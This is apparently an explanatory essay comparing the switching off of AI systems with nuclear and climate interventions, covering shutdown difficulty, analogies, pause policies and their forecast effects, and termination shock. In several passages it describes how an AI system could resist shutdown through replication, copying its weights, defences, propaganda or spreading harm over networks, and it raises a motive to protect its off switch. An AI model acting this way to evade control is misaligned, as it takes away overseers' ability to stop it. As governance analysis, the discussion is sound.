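# Comparing AI shutdown with nuclear and climate interventions

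## What is being compared when people ask whether AI can be turned off

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is a program running on physical machines, so in principle somebody can cut its power. Whether people could in practice stop a dangerous one is disputed in AI governance, the field that studies how rules and institutions might control the technology. In much of the dispute, people compare stopping AI with older cases, such as closing factories to cut emissions, shutting down a reactor or banning bomb tests. In 2023 officials at the British Foreign Office asked Oliver Sourbut, a researcher who works on AI risk, "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" *Can't we just unplug it?*, his published answer, lists six properties that can make any system hard to stop, whether or not it uses computers.

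### Six properties of things that are hard to stop

Rapidity means that a system gains power or does damage faster than anyone can react, including someone ready to turn it off. Sourbut's example is an explosive device that is already detonating. The AI version is the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI and each gain speeds up the next. Imperceptibility means that people don't notice a system's growing power or harmful purpose until it is too late to act. The example here is a treacherous coup, where everyone knows that the general commands an army but not what the general plans to do with it. Foresight and quick reactions can each make up for a lack of the other. Astronomers who spot a meteorite early enough have time to prepare, and a quick or lucky person may escape a flash flood despite having little warning.

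A robust system has no single part whose removal stops it. Sourbut gives the internet as an example. Software engineers regard a single point of failure as a serious flaw, and they plan for someone pulling the power supply from some of their machines. So companies already pay, for ordinary commercial reasons, to make their services hard to stop by cutting power.

When other things depend on a system, removing it causes collateral damage. A large bank is "too big to fail" because other valuable things depend on it, and the people who would lose them have a reason to fight its removal. Sourbut notes that this makes it unclear who "we" are in "can we unplug it", since the people who want the system gone may not be the people who depend on it. He observes that this problem already causes trouble in the relatively clear-cut case of climate risk and energy production.

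Defence covers anything a system can do, or threaten to do, to an attacker. Militaries are the obvious example. An AI system might acquire weapons, but Sourbut also counts propaganda and legal protection as defences. Expansionism, the last property, covers replication and growth, as with invasive species, and tends to bring the other properties with it. Many copies make a system robust, and exponential growth is easy to overlook until it is suddenly too fast. Software is easy to copy, and Sourbut points out that people are liable to copy AI systems themselves, whatever the systems do. Once something is spreading, the usual remedies are to remove the resources it feeds on or wait until they run out, as with some wildfires.

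Enough of any one of the six properties can make a system hard to turn off, and most of them don't require the system to want anything. Sourbut deliberately set aside whether a machine would have a motive to protect its off switch, a question discussed by thinkers from Alan Turing to Stuart Russell, and covered only the mechanics. He expected dependence to cause problems soonest, and thought emotional attachment to AI companions might matter as much as economic need. He did not specify how much of a property is too much, so the list works better as a set of questions to ask about a system than as a test.

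The nuclear and climate cases illustrate different difficulties on this list. An explosion is an example of rapidity, while energy production is an example of dependence. Sourbut also puts climate feedback under rapidity, with a question mark, as something slow that people might still fail to catch in time. Someone who compares AI to a bomb and someone who compares it to the fossil fuel industry may therefore seem to disagree about how hard AI is to stop, but they are describing different difficulties and both may be right.

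### Three things called shutdown

"Unplugging" is ambiguous too. It can mean switching off a running AI system, which ends its computation; withdrawing a trained model, which ends all use of it by those who control it; or halting development, which stops one developer or all of them from training more capable models.

These are different things because of how developers make AI models. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts a very large collection of numbers until the model's outputs score well on some measure. The finished numbers, called the model weights, are stored in a file that anyone who has it can copy. If the developer publishes the file for anyone to download and run, the model has open weights. Training and running a model both take compute, which can mean processing power or the total number of calculations. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of compute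 in one place, while running a single copy takes far less.

If the police cut the power to a data centre, they switch off whatever is running there, but the weights survive on a disk and somebody can load them elsewhere. A developer that holds the only copies can go further and withdraw the model. If the weights are open or stolen, the developer accomplishes little by ending its own service, because control of the model has passed to everyone who has the file. A halt to development, even a worldwide one, would prevent new models but leave existing ones in place.

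A comparison can be sound for one of these and fail for another. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) stresses a fortunate similarity between AI and the bomb, which is that both need finite physical inputs. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel, and an advanced model needs advanced chips. The comparison is promising for halting development, since a developer that cannot get enough chips cannot train the next model. It fails for withdrawing a model that has already been released. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once someone releases the weights. Each new bomb uses up fresh material, but copying a file uses up almost nothing, and whoever runs the copy needs only enough chips to run it, not to train it. Switching off a model also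 differs from shutting down a reactor, because copies of the model may be running in other countries, while a reactor cannot be copied.

### Arguing from one case to another

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, the source, to draw a conclusion about an unfamiliar one, the target. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the form: the source resembles the target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target has that feature or something like it. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example: governments regulate cigarettes, which might do more harm than good, so they should also regulate AI, which might do more harm than good too.

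Resemblance alone is too cheap to support a conclusion. The encyclopedia borrows an illustration from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", said of line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, and it would be absurd to expect congruent lines to do likewise. Nothing connects the shared feature to the outcome. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, therefore required in 1966 that the shared feature be causally tied to the outcome in the source, and that no essential part of that causal story be known to be missing from the target. With her requirement written in, the argument looks like this:

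1. The source has feature F and outcome O.
2. The target has feature F.
3. F is what produces O.
4. So expect O in the target.

Even when all three premises are true, the conclusion may be false, because something else in the target may block the outcome. The encyclopedia also describes Hesse's causal requirement as too strict in general, since it would rule out analogies in mathematics. The requirement seems about right for predictions about whether people can stop a technology.

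The form also shows which differences matter. A disanalogy is a difference between source and target that bears on the conclusion. For example, uranium is radioactive and computer chips are not. This difference is irrelevant to an argument about whether factories can make enough of either, but it is a disanalogy if the argument depends on inspectors finding hidden stocks with a radiation detector.

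An opponent can attack such an argument by denying that AI has the feature or that the feature produced the outcome. For example, people who are hopeful about controlling AI argue that only nine countries have nuclear bombs because few countries can make the materials. Advanced AI depends on chips that few companies can make, so they conclude that governments should be able to keep it in few hands.

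Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that AI has no input equivalent to plutonium or enriched uranium, which are "excludable", meaning that those who hold them can keep others from getting them. Advanced chips come closest, because the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their production, using machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, and NVIDIA dominates their design. But smugglers have reportedly moved advanced NVIDIA chips into China on a large scale, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Trained models are software that companies want to sell widely.

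Smuggling shows that people can evade chip controls, but people also evaded nuclear controls without making them useless. The ease of copying software is a more serious difference, though it mainly makes withdrawing a model harder. Someone who wants to halt the training of larger models could accept that software is easy to copy and still hope to control the chips.

The causal premise of the nuclear argument can also be challenged. In Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, Carl Robichaud, who directs grants on nuclear risk, argues that there are only nine nuclear states chiefly because most countries decided that the bomb's disadvantages outweighed its benefits. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Forecasters at the time tended to assume that the barriers were technical, and those barriers were falling. Robichaud attributes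 the restraint to a mixture of security guarantees from allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a spreading norm against acquiring the weapons. Scarce material still mattered because the controls could restrict access to it. But if he is right, a choke point in the chip supply would not be enough to contain AI, though containment might still be possible without a perfect one.

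People usually use the climate comparison to argue that nobody will hold back on AI until a treaty binds everyone. Every country benefits from lower emissions wherever the cuts take place, but each pays for its own cuts. Each therefore prefers to free-ride on the others' cuts, and the world cuts too little. Restraint in AI, according to this argument, would have the same structure.

The claim about climate is open to dispute, as is the claim about AI. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) draws on quantitative data, archives and interviews with elites, and finds only weak evidence that free-riding explains climate policy. Governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do, and whether or not a treaty that deals with free-riding is in force. The paper instead points to distributive conflict within countries, between those who would gain from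 a policy and those who would lose. It in effect concedes that many of the observed patterns fit both explanations, so those patterns cannot establish either one. Still, anyone who argues from climate to AI needs better evidence that free-riding is the cause. If domestic conflict is the cause, the comparison should examine who inside each country would lose from a halt to AI.

### Two games

Game theory gives the claim about free-riding an exact form. Imagine two countries, A and B, each deciding whether to cooperate in some costly restraint. In the tables below, the first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets, with higher numbers better. This is a prisoner's dilemma:

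| | B cooperates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A does not | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by not cooperating and 3 by cooperating. If B does not cooperate, A gets 2 by not cooperating and 1 by cooperating. So A does better by not cooperating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, though both would have preferred the 3 each they would get if they both cooperated.

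Now exchange the 3s and the 4s. The result is a coordination game:

| | B cooperates | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A does not | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A's best choice depends on what A expects B to do. If A expects B to cooperate, A should cooperate too, for a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and otherwise A should not cooperate. The good outcome, where both cooperate, and the bad one, where neither does, are therefore both stable.

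The difference is clear when A is unsure whether B will cooperate. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from cooperating and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 2*p* from not cooperating. Not cooperating is better by exactly 1, however much A trusts B. In the coordination game, A can expect 1 + 3*p* from cooperating and 2 + *p* from not cooperating, so A should cooperate whenever *p* is above one half. Reassuring A about B can therefore solve a coordination game, but solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for instance with a penalty for not cooperating.

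Calling a problem a prisoner's dilemma "like climate change" means claiming that each side would prefer to press on even if it were certain that the other had stopped. Writers have modelled the race to build AI both with and without this preference, and the label alone gives no reason to choose either model.

### Whether analogies prove anything

A broader objection is that most AI analogies persuade people without proving anything. An analogy gives the listener a vivid, complete picture of how future AI will behave, which can feel like a model even when no credible model supports it. Speakers also choose their analogies selectively. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which is charming when young but able to maul its keeper when grown, could have chosen a golden retriever instead. The chimpanzee example shows that a well-treated creature might turn dangerous, but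 not that this is likely, unless the speaker can explain why AI resembles a chimpanzee more than a dog.

On this view, analogies are useful for explaining an idea but weak as evidence. They become stronger if someone gathers every relevant case, including those that don't fit the analogy, and counts how often the outcome occurred. For shutdown, that would mean looking at technologies that governments tried to stop and how each attempt turned out, rather than citing only the bomb test ban or only a missed emissions target.

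This objection seems right about much of the public argument, and it matters in practice. *AI is Like…*, the Institute for Law & AI's literature review of AI metaphors, holds that framings and metaphors can strongly affect how policy develops. But nobody can observe systems that do not yet exist, so the main alternative to analogy is often to extend a current trend, and choosing the trend also takes judgement. An analogy at least makes its source explicit, so critics can inspect it.

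Hatz (2025) replies differently in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, arguing that an analogy can be useful without close similarity because people use it for more than prediction. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, then followed up reference lists. Hatz kept 43 works that aimed to give insight into AI risk or governance by drawing explicitly on the nuclear domain, and these fall into four problem areas.

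- Some study the early development and governance of a transformative technology. They examine the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret, for example, or the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal after the war to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body.
- Others deal with international security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues rework mutual assured destruction as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which the threat of attack on critical AI infrastructure deters any one state from seeking dominance.
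- A third group concerns international institutions and agreements. Here the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, is a frequent model, and most analyses also stress how poorly it would transfer.
- The newest work looks at domestic safety regulation, and borrows from nuclear power the idea that operators must show in advance that certain risks stay below a set level.

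None of these areas is mainly about the emergency shutdown of a reactor, the most literal off switch in the nuclear domain. The nuclear analogy in this literature is mostly about governing development and competition, so it is less helpful for understanding how to switch off a running system than the size of the literature suggests.

Hatz grants that AI differs from nuclear technology in the usual ways. It is software, it develops quickly, private companies lead it, and there is no agreement on its dangers like the one that followed Hiroshima. Even the comparison between chips and uranium is incomplete, because releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel. But the nuclear case can supply warnings, as well as concepts such as deterrence and stability that help people describe a different situation precisely. It can also widen the range of proposals that people take seriously, because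 statesmen once discussed giving up control of atomic energy to an international authority.

This largely answers the objection for concepts and imagination, since neither use assumes that AI will turn out as the bomb did, and so neither needs the causal premise. The answer is more mixed for warnings. When the lesson is that a nuclear policy worked because of some feature that AI lacks, it rests on the difference between the two technologies, as Hatz argues. But another lesson in the review is that AI proposals which lock in one country's lead will fail, because the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. That is a prediction from one case, and it needs both the similarity and the causal premise. Hatz also looked only for authors who had already chosen to draw lessons from nuclear history, and excluded those who made no recommendations, so the review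 can show how the analogy is used but not whether it is better than the alternatives.

Comparing two problems attribute by attribute is one way to avoid picking only the similarities that suit an argument. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions. It notes that nuclear weapons have mainly military value, with weak economic incentives to develop them, and that very high barriers to entry kept the capability limited to a few actors. The entries are the author's qualitative assessments, and another author might fill in the table differently.

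Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, similarly compares climate change and AI risk, using a different set of eight attributes: scientific certainty, spatiality, temporality, linearity, path dependence, accountability, capacity to address the problem, and costs. Ojanen concludes that climate change might be the harder long-term problem to govern, because it sets present and future generations against each other more plainly than AI risk does. That ranking depends on how much weight conflict between generations deserves. For someone asking how quickly a government could act, linearity (whether effects grow in proportion to their causes) may matter more. Ojanen also finds that both problems could produce irreversible effects, through a climate tipping point or an advanced AI system whose aims diverge from those of its makers, and recommends precaution in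 both cases because nobody knows where the points of no return lie.

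## Turning off factories: what stops, what remains and what breaks

When a coal-burning factory closes, it stops adding carbon dioxide to the air, but the carbon dioxide it has already emitted stays there. Climate scientists distinguish a flow, the rate at which an amount grows or drains, from a stock, the amount that has built up. The usual illustration is a bath, since turning off the tap does not empty it. For any year:

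change in stock = amount added − amount removed

People add roughly 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere each year, and oceans and plants absorb about half that much. Their uptake depends mostly on how much has already built up in the atmosphere, so it continues when emissions fall. Emissions would therefore have to drop by about half before the amount in the atmosphere stopped growing.

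### The lockdowns of 2020

In 2020 governments closed much of the world economy to slow the spread of Covid-19, an unintended test of how a shutdown affects emissions. Le Quéré and colleagues (2020) estimated in *Nature Climate Change* that daily global emissions reached their low point in early April, at 17% below the 2019 average. Over the whole year, emissions from fossil fuels fell by 5.4%, according to the *Global Carbon Budget 2021*.

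The concentration of carbon dioxide in the air still rose, from about 410 parts per million in 2019 to just over 412 in 2020. The 5.4% fall in emissions was about 2 billion tonnes, and about 7.8 billion tonnes are needed to raise the concentration by one part per million. Even if every tonne had otherwise stayed in the air, the lockdowns would have lowered the concentration by only a quarter of one part per million. Natural variation can change the yearly rise by about four times that much, mainly because plants take up more carbon in some years than in others. In 2021 emissions rebounded by about 5%, because the cars, power stations and factories were still there.

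A complete stop would do more. *Is there warming in the pipeline?* (MacDougall et al., 2020) compared 18 climate models. In the main experiment, modellers let emissions reach a total of 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon and then set them to zero. Fifty years later, the average temperature change was −0.07 °C, with models ranging from 0.36 °C of cooling to 0.29 °C of warming. Oceans and plants keep removing carbon dioxide, which weakens the greenhouse effect, but the deep ocean nearly offsets this because it draws less heat from the surface as it warms.

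That result covers only carbon dioxide. Factories and ships also emit particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. These particles fall out of the air within weeks, so ending all emissions would also remove some cooling. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change judged in its 2018 report on 1.5 °C that stopping all emissions at once would probably add less than half a degree of warming over the following two or three decades. Either way, the temperature would stay near the level it had reached, and people would still live with the damage it causes.

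### What a data centre leaves behind

Cutting the power to a data centre immediately stops its computation and any harm the computation was directly causing. In this respect AI is easier to stop than warming, because carbon dioxide traps heat just by being in the air, whereas model weights on a disk do nothing until somebody runs them. But somebody could run them again after a shutdown, so it matters what the shutdown leaves in place and how soon work could resume.

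- An operator with working machines can load the surviving weights within minutes or hours. An interrupted training run survives too, because developers regularly save their progress. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta counted 466 interruptions during 54 days of training one large model, and still spent over 90% of that time on useful training.
- Copies in other data centres keep running, including any that strangers have made from open weights.
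- Researchers have published many of the basic methods, and a shutdown does not make anyone forget them.
- The chips are still there unless somebody destroys or removes them. Replacing a whole site takes longer, though perhaps not very long for a rich company with chips on order. Elon Musk's company xAI says that it set up its first large data centre in Memphis, inside a disused factory, in 122 days.
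- The trained people can start work elsewhere within weeks, and their skills last for years.

A police raid on one data centre might therefore delay its owner by a day or by several months, depending mostly on whether the owner gets the chips back. A country that slows down for a while keeps its chips, and Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research.

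Halting development everywhere would be closer to reaching zero emissions, because existing models would stay in use at roughly the level they had reached. But in AI the stock can keep growing after the visible flow has ended. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, discuss a suggestion by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Companies under such a limit would still have a reason to look for better training methods, and the unused methods would build up into what is called an overhang. A rival might steal these methods, or a company that broke the limit might use them to catch up very quickly. Larsen and colleagues support the limit anyway, arguing that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the harm from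 the later rush outweighs the benefit of the extra time.

Investment does fall during a long stop. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that a pause would probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period of low funding. In wolajacy's view, investment drives short-run progress and depends on momentum, so once investors lose confidence, only the slow improvement of chips remains. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the risk of never restarting is low. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters expect, people are unlikely to forget about it.

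A pause could plausibly continue past its planned end because funding was no longer available. It is much less plausible that it would last forever, since the methods would remain and the chips needed to use them would keep getting cheaper.

### One developer stopping alone

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried a small version of a halt. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then shape the model for particular tasks in post-training. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that current models stayed available and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety-related work.

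Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend, and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and says it is probably slightly too low.

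The estimate comes from a computer simulation of AI progress. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes an earlier version, which predicts when AI will reach milestones such as fully automating coding. The simulation tracks effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as if they were extra processing power. More effective compute produces more capable AI, which speeds up research and leads to better algorithms. Nobody knows the right settings for each step, so the forecasters use a range of values and report the median. To judge a policy, they compare a milestone's predicted date with and without that policy.

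The forecast depends heavily on one setting, the amount of effective compute needed to automate coding. The forecasters first estimated this from the length of the coding tasks that AI could complete. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that one assumption about how that length grows could move the date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. By August 2026 the forecasters preferred a different anchor, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They take the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers, subtract one, and estimate how long the remainder takes to double. If programmers work 1.5 times as fast, the remainder is 0.5. Two doublings bring it to 2, which means programmers work three times as fast.

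A six-week delay to pretraining can set the milestone back by only a few days because everything else continues. If progress continues at a fraction *f* of its usual speed during those 42 days, the milestone arrives 42 × (1 − *f*) days late. A result of 2.5 days implies an *f* of about 0.94, which means that pretraining one model on time accounts for about 6% of progress over those weeks. The simulation does not use this formula, but a sceptic of its result would have to dispute that 6% share. Someone who thinks that most research must wait for the next pretrained model should expect a longer delay, perhaps approaching the full six weeks. Larsen and colleagues, by contrast, find it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI that matches the best human AI researchers.

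The simulation also has a mixed record. In November 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI itself. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large below 4%. The group now expects AI to automate AI research in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. The exact number of days is therefore not very reliable. The comparison with other measures is more useful because it depends less on getting the date right.

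Amodei has also proposed a waiting period, during which a company could not use a new model to help build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining one model six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
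| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

All these figures come from the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the project's simulation and got similar results for waiting periods. They attribute the modest effect to researchers carrying on with the last model they were allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. Since they used the same simulation, their agreement supports the calculations but doesn't test the assumptions. The pattern still makes sense, because a measure that removes one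 input for a few weeks does much less than one that permanently restricts the compute on which most of the research runs.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This partly conflicts with the forecasters' estimate. If the pause delays progress by only 2 or 3 days, Anthropic would lose little of its research lead, although it could still lose customers by launching a product later.

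The factory comparison misleads in another way about what one actor can achieve by stopping alone. Emissions add up, so closing one factory cuts the world's total by the amount that factory emitted, provided no other factory makes up its output. But dangerous AI capabilities arrive when the first developer reaches them. If the leader is 12 months away and its nearest rival is 15 months away, a six-month halt by the leader delays their arrival by only three months, and a halt by the rival alone does not delay it at all.

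But the rival's date may move too. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. In the example, the delay would then be longer than three months.

A company that pauses alone also uses up some of its lead, which it then can't use later. In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) objects to companies stopping alone with no plan for what happens if others race on. If a worldwide pause proves impossible, he wants safety-minded leaders to save their lead until just before superintelligence, because they could then use very advanced AI for alignment research. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) replies that a sensible lone pause is limited or conditional. Under such a pause, the company moves its staff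 to alignment and product work, and resumes training if nobody follows. Anthropic's delay fits Irving's description better than the open-ended stop that Alexander criticises, and if the forecasters are right, it used up very little of the company's lead.

### Who loses when the supply stops

Anthropic's delay took nothing away from its existing customers. Stopping something that people already use is harder. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy. Closing a coal mine costs its workers their wages, and raising the price of fuel hurts people who have to drive to work. The benefit of a cooler climate is spread across everyone and arrives over decades, so the losers have a stronger reason to organise than the winners do. The fossil fuel industry also lobbies against such measures. In November 2018, a planned rise in French fuel taxes brought hundreds of thousands of "yellow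 vest" protesters, most of them fuel customers, onto the roads, and the government dropped the increase the next month.

Dependence also changes what governments do when a supply fails for other reasons. After Russia cut gas deliveries to Europe in 2022, Germany brought coal-fired power stations back into service despite its climate targets, because it needed electricity that winter.

AI has gained users very quickly. OpenAI said in September 2026 that 1.2 billion people used its products each week. But in a Gallup survey of American employees for the third quarter of 2026, 53% said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and only 16% said they used it daily. Counting users overstates dependence among people who consult a chatbot once a month and would hardly notice its absence. It understates the dependence of a company that has rebuilt its customer service around a chatbot and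 might be unable to answer customers' calls without it.

A developer has commercial reasons to keep a suspect model on the market. The blog post *Just switch it off* lists lost profit, bad publicity and lost market share, and predicts that users will resist losing a favourite model even if it does badly on safety tests. *Can't we just unplug it?* suggests that the problem will be worse for AI than for climate, because people find it harder to agree on sacrifices when the danger is less certain.

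The effects of withdrawing an AI model depend largely on whether users have a substitute. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. Customers who lose one company's best models can switch to its weaker ones or to a competitor. This makes withdrawing a single model less disruptive, but the withdrawal also achieves less if the competitor's model has the same fault. Withdrawing every model of a certain kind would protect people better but leave users without a substitute.

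### When stopping does the damage

People opposed the French fuel tax because they would lose money. Sometimes an abrupt stop is itself a disaster, even for those who wanted it. The clearest example is a proposal to cool the planet by having aircraft release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. There it would form tiny droplets that reflect some sunlight back into space. Volcanoes show that this works. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, the world cooled by about half a degree, and the effect faded within a few years as the droplets fell out of the stratosphere.

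Because the droplets fall out quickly, the aircraft have to keep flying. The carbon dioxide stays in the air, and if people keep emitting it, the hidden warming grows. If the flights suddenly stopped, most of the cooling would vanish within a year or two and the hidden warming would appear quickly. Researchers call this rapid warming termination shock.

Jones and colleagues (2013) used 11 climate models to study what happens when solar dimming ends suddenly. They raised carbon dioxide by 1% a year, dimmed the sun just enough to cancel the warming, and switched the dimming off after 50 years. Temperatures rose rapidly in every model. Suppose reflective droplets were offsetting 1 °C of warming. At the recent pace of roughly 0.2 °C a decade, that warming would have taken about 50 years to build up. After a sudden stop, much of it could arrive within ten years, leaving farmers and wildlife far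 less time to adapt.

*The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) argues that the danger is real but avoidable. The cooling would take months to fade, which gives countries time to restart the flights, and they could keep spare aircraft ready. They could also wind the programme down over decades. The shock would occur only if the programme was masking a large amount of warming, stopped suddenly and did not resume.

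Reliance on AI could come to resemble this if AI held back the effects of a problem that was getting worse unnoticed, such as loss of skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who used AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall, but it suggests that switching off a tool can leave its users worse off than if they had never had it. The harm would be greater if hospitals had meanwhile trained fewer specialists, because training replacements takes years.

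Security is a closer match. Amodei argues that AI systems are likely to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously. If banks and hospitals come to rely on AI to block attacks while the attackers' AI improves, the defences will hide the attackers' growing ability, much as the droplets hide warming. If governments then withdrew the defenders' models while criminals kept theirs, banks and hospitals would face the full force of the attacks at once.

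The comparison applies only to some kinds of stop. Halting development would not cause this kind of shock straight away, because today's models would stay in service, though defenders might fall behind if attackers ignored the halt. Switching off or withdrawing models could cause one, but only where people had lost the ability to manage without them. Parker and Irvine's remedies apply fairly well to the hospital, which can have doctors practise unaided and phase a tool out slowly. They apply less well to security, where the only adequate backup for an AI defence may be another AI.

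## Getting clear of a blast: speed, distance and chain reactions

Some dangers leave no time to phase out a tool slowly. On 6 December 1917 the *Mont-Blanc*, a French cargo ship carrying nearly 3,000 tonnes of explosives, caught fire after a collision in the harbour of Halifax, Nova Scotia. The crew knew what was on board, so they rowed for the shore and ran, and all but one survived. The townspeople could see only that a ship was on fire, and many watched from their windows. The ship blew up about twenty minutes after the collision and killed nearly 2,000 people.

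Escaping an explosion requires a warning, enough time to move, and harm that weakens with distance. The people at the windows had time and somewhere to go, but nobody had warned them.

### How far is far enough

A blast weakens as it travels because a fixed amount of energy spreads through more and more air. Volume grows with the cube of the radius. The distance at which the blast still has a given pressure therefore grows only with the cube root of the yield, which is the energy the bomb releases:

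radius = constant × yield^(1/3)

A bomb a thousand times as powerful has a blast that reaches ten times as far, because the distance grows with the cube root of the energy released. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, the energy of 15,000 tonnes of TNT, and its blast was strong enough to wreck most houses out to roughly 1.7 km. Castle Bravo, which the United States tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954, had a thousand times that yield. If it exploded over a city at ten times the height of the Hiroshima explosion, it would wreck houses out to about 17 km. That is a hundred times the area, but someone 30 km away would still be outside it.

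The rule applies only to blast pressure. Fallout goes where the wind carries it, and Castle Bravo's fell on a Japanese fishing boat about 130 km away, outside the danger zone the Americans had announced. The whole crew became ill and one man died that year. Moving away after the detonation also does little good, because the blast takes about 45 seconds to travel 17 km, and in that time a runner might cover 250 metres.

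People have had decades of warning and time to act on global warming, but distance does not protect them from it. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere within a year or two, so a tonne emitted in Ohio warms Bangladesh as much as a tonne emitted in Dhaka. A family can move away from a flooding coast, but the atmosphere has changed everywhere on Earth.

Distance also doesn't protect against an AI whose effects travel over networks. A signal in an optical fibre can reach the far side of the world in about a tenth of a second. In January 2003 the internet was hit by SQL Slammer, a worm, which is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. The number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and within ten minutes the worm had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet. Disconnecting a computer protects it better than distance does, though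 not perfectly. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection, probably after somebody carried it in on a USB stick.

Slammer was 376 bytes long, and a leading AI model is vastly larger. If a model's weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, copying them at one gigabit per second takes more than two hours. The copy then needs a machine with suitable chips and enough memory. An AI would therefore spread far more slowly than a worm, and people might notice the traffic. But an AI can do harm at a distance without copying itself, by sending out something small, such as a worm it has written.

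That leaves warning and time, which depend on how quickly an AI's abilities grow. People who expect sudden growth often compare it to a nuclear chain reaction.

### How a chain reaction grows

When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, a process called fission. Fission releases energy and two or three neutrons. Some of these escape or are absorbed by other materials, and the rest split more nuclei. The reproduction factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If one fission starts the process, generation *n* contains *k*ⁿ fissions on average.

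| *k* | Fissions in generation 1,000, for each one at the start |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.001 | 2.7 |
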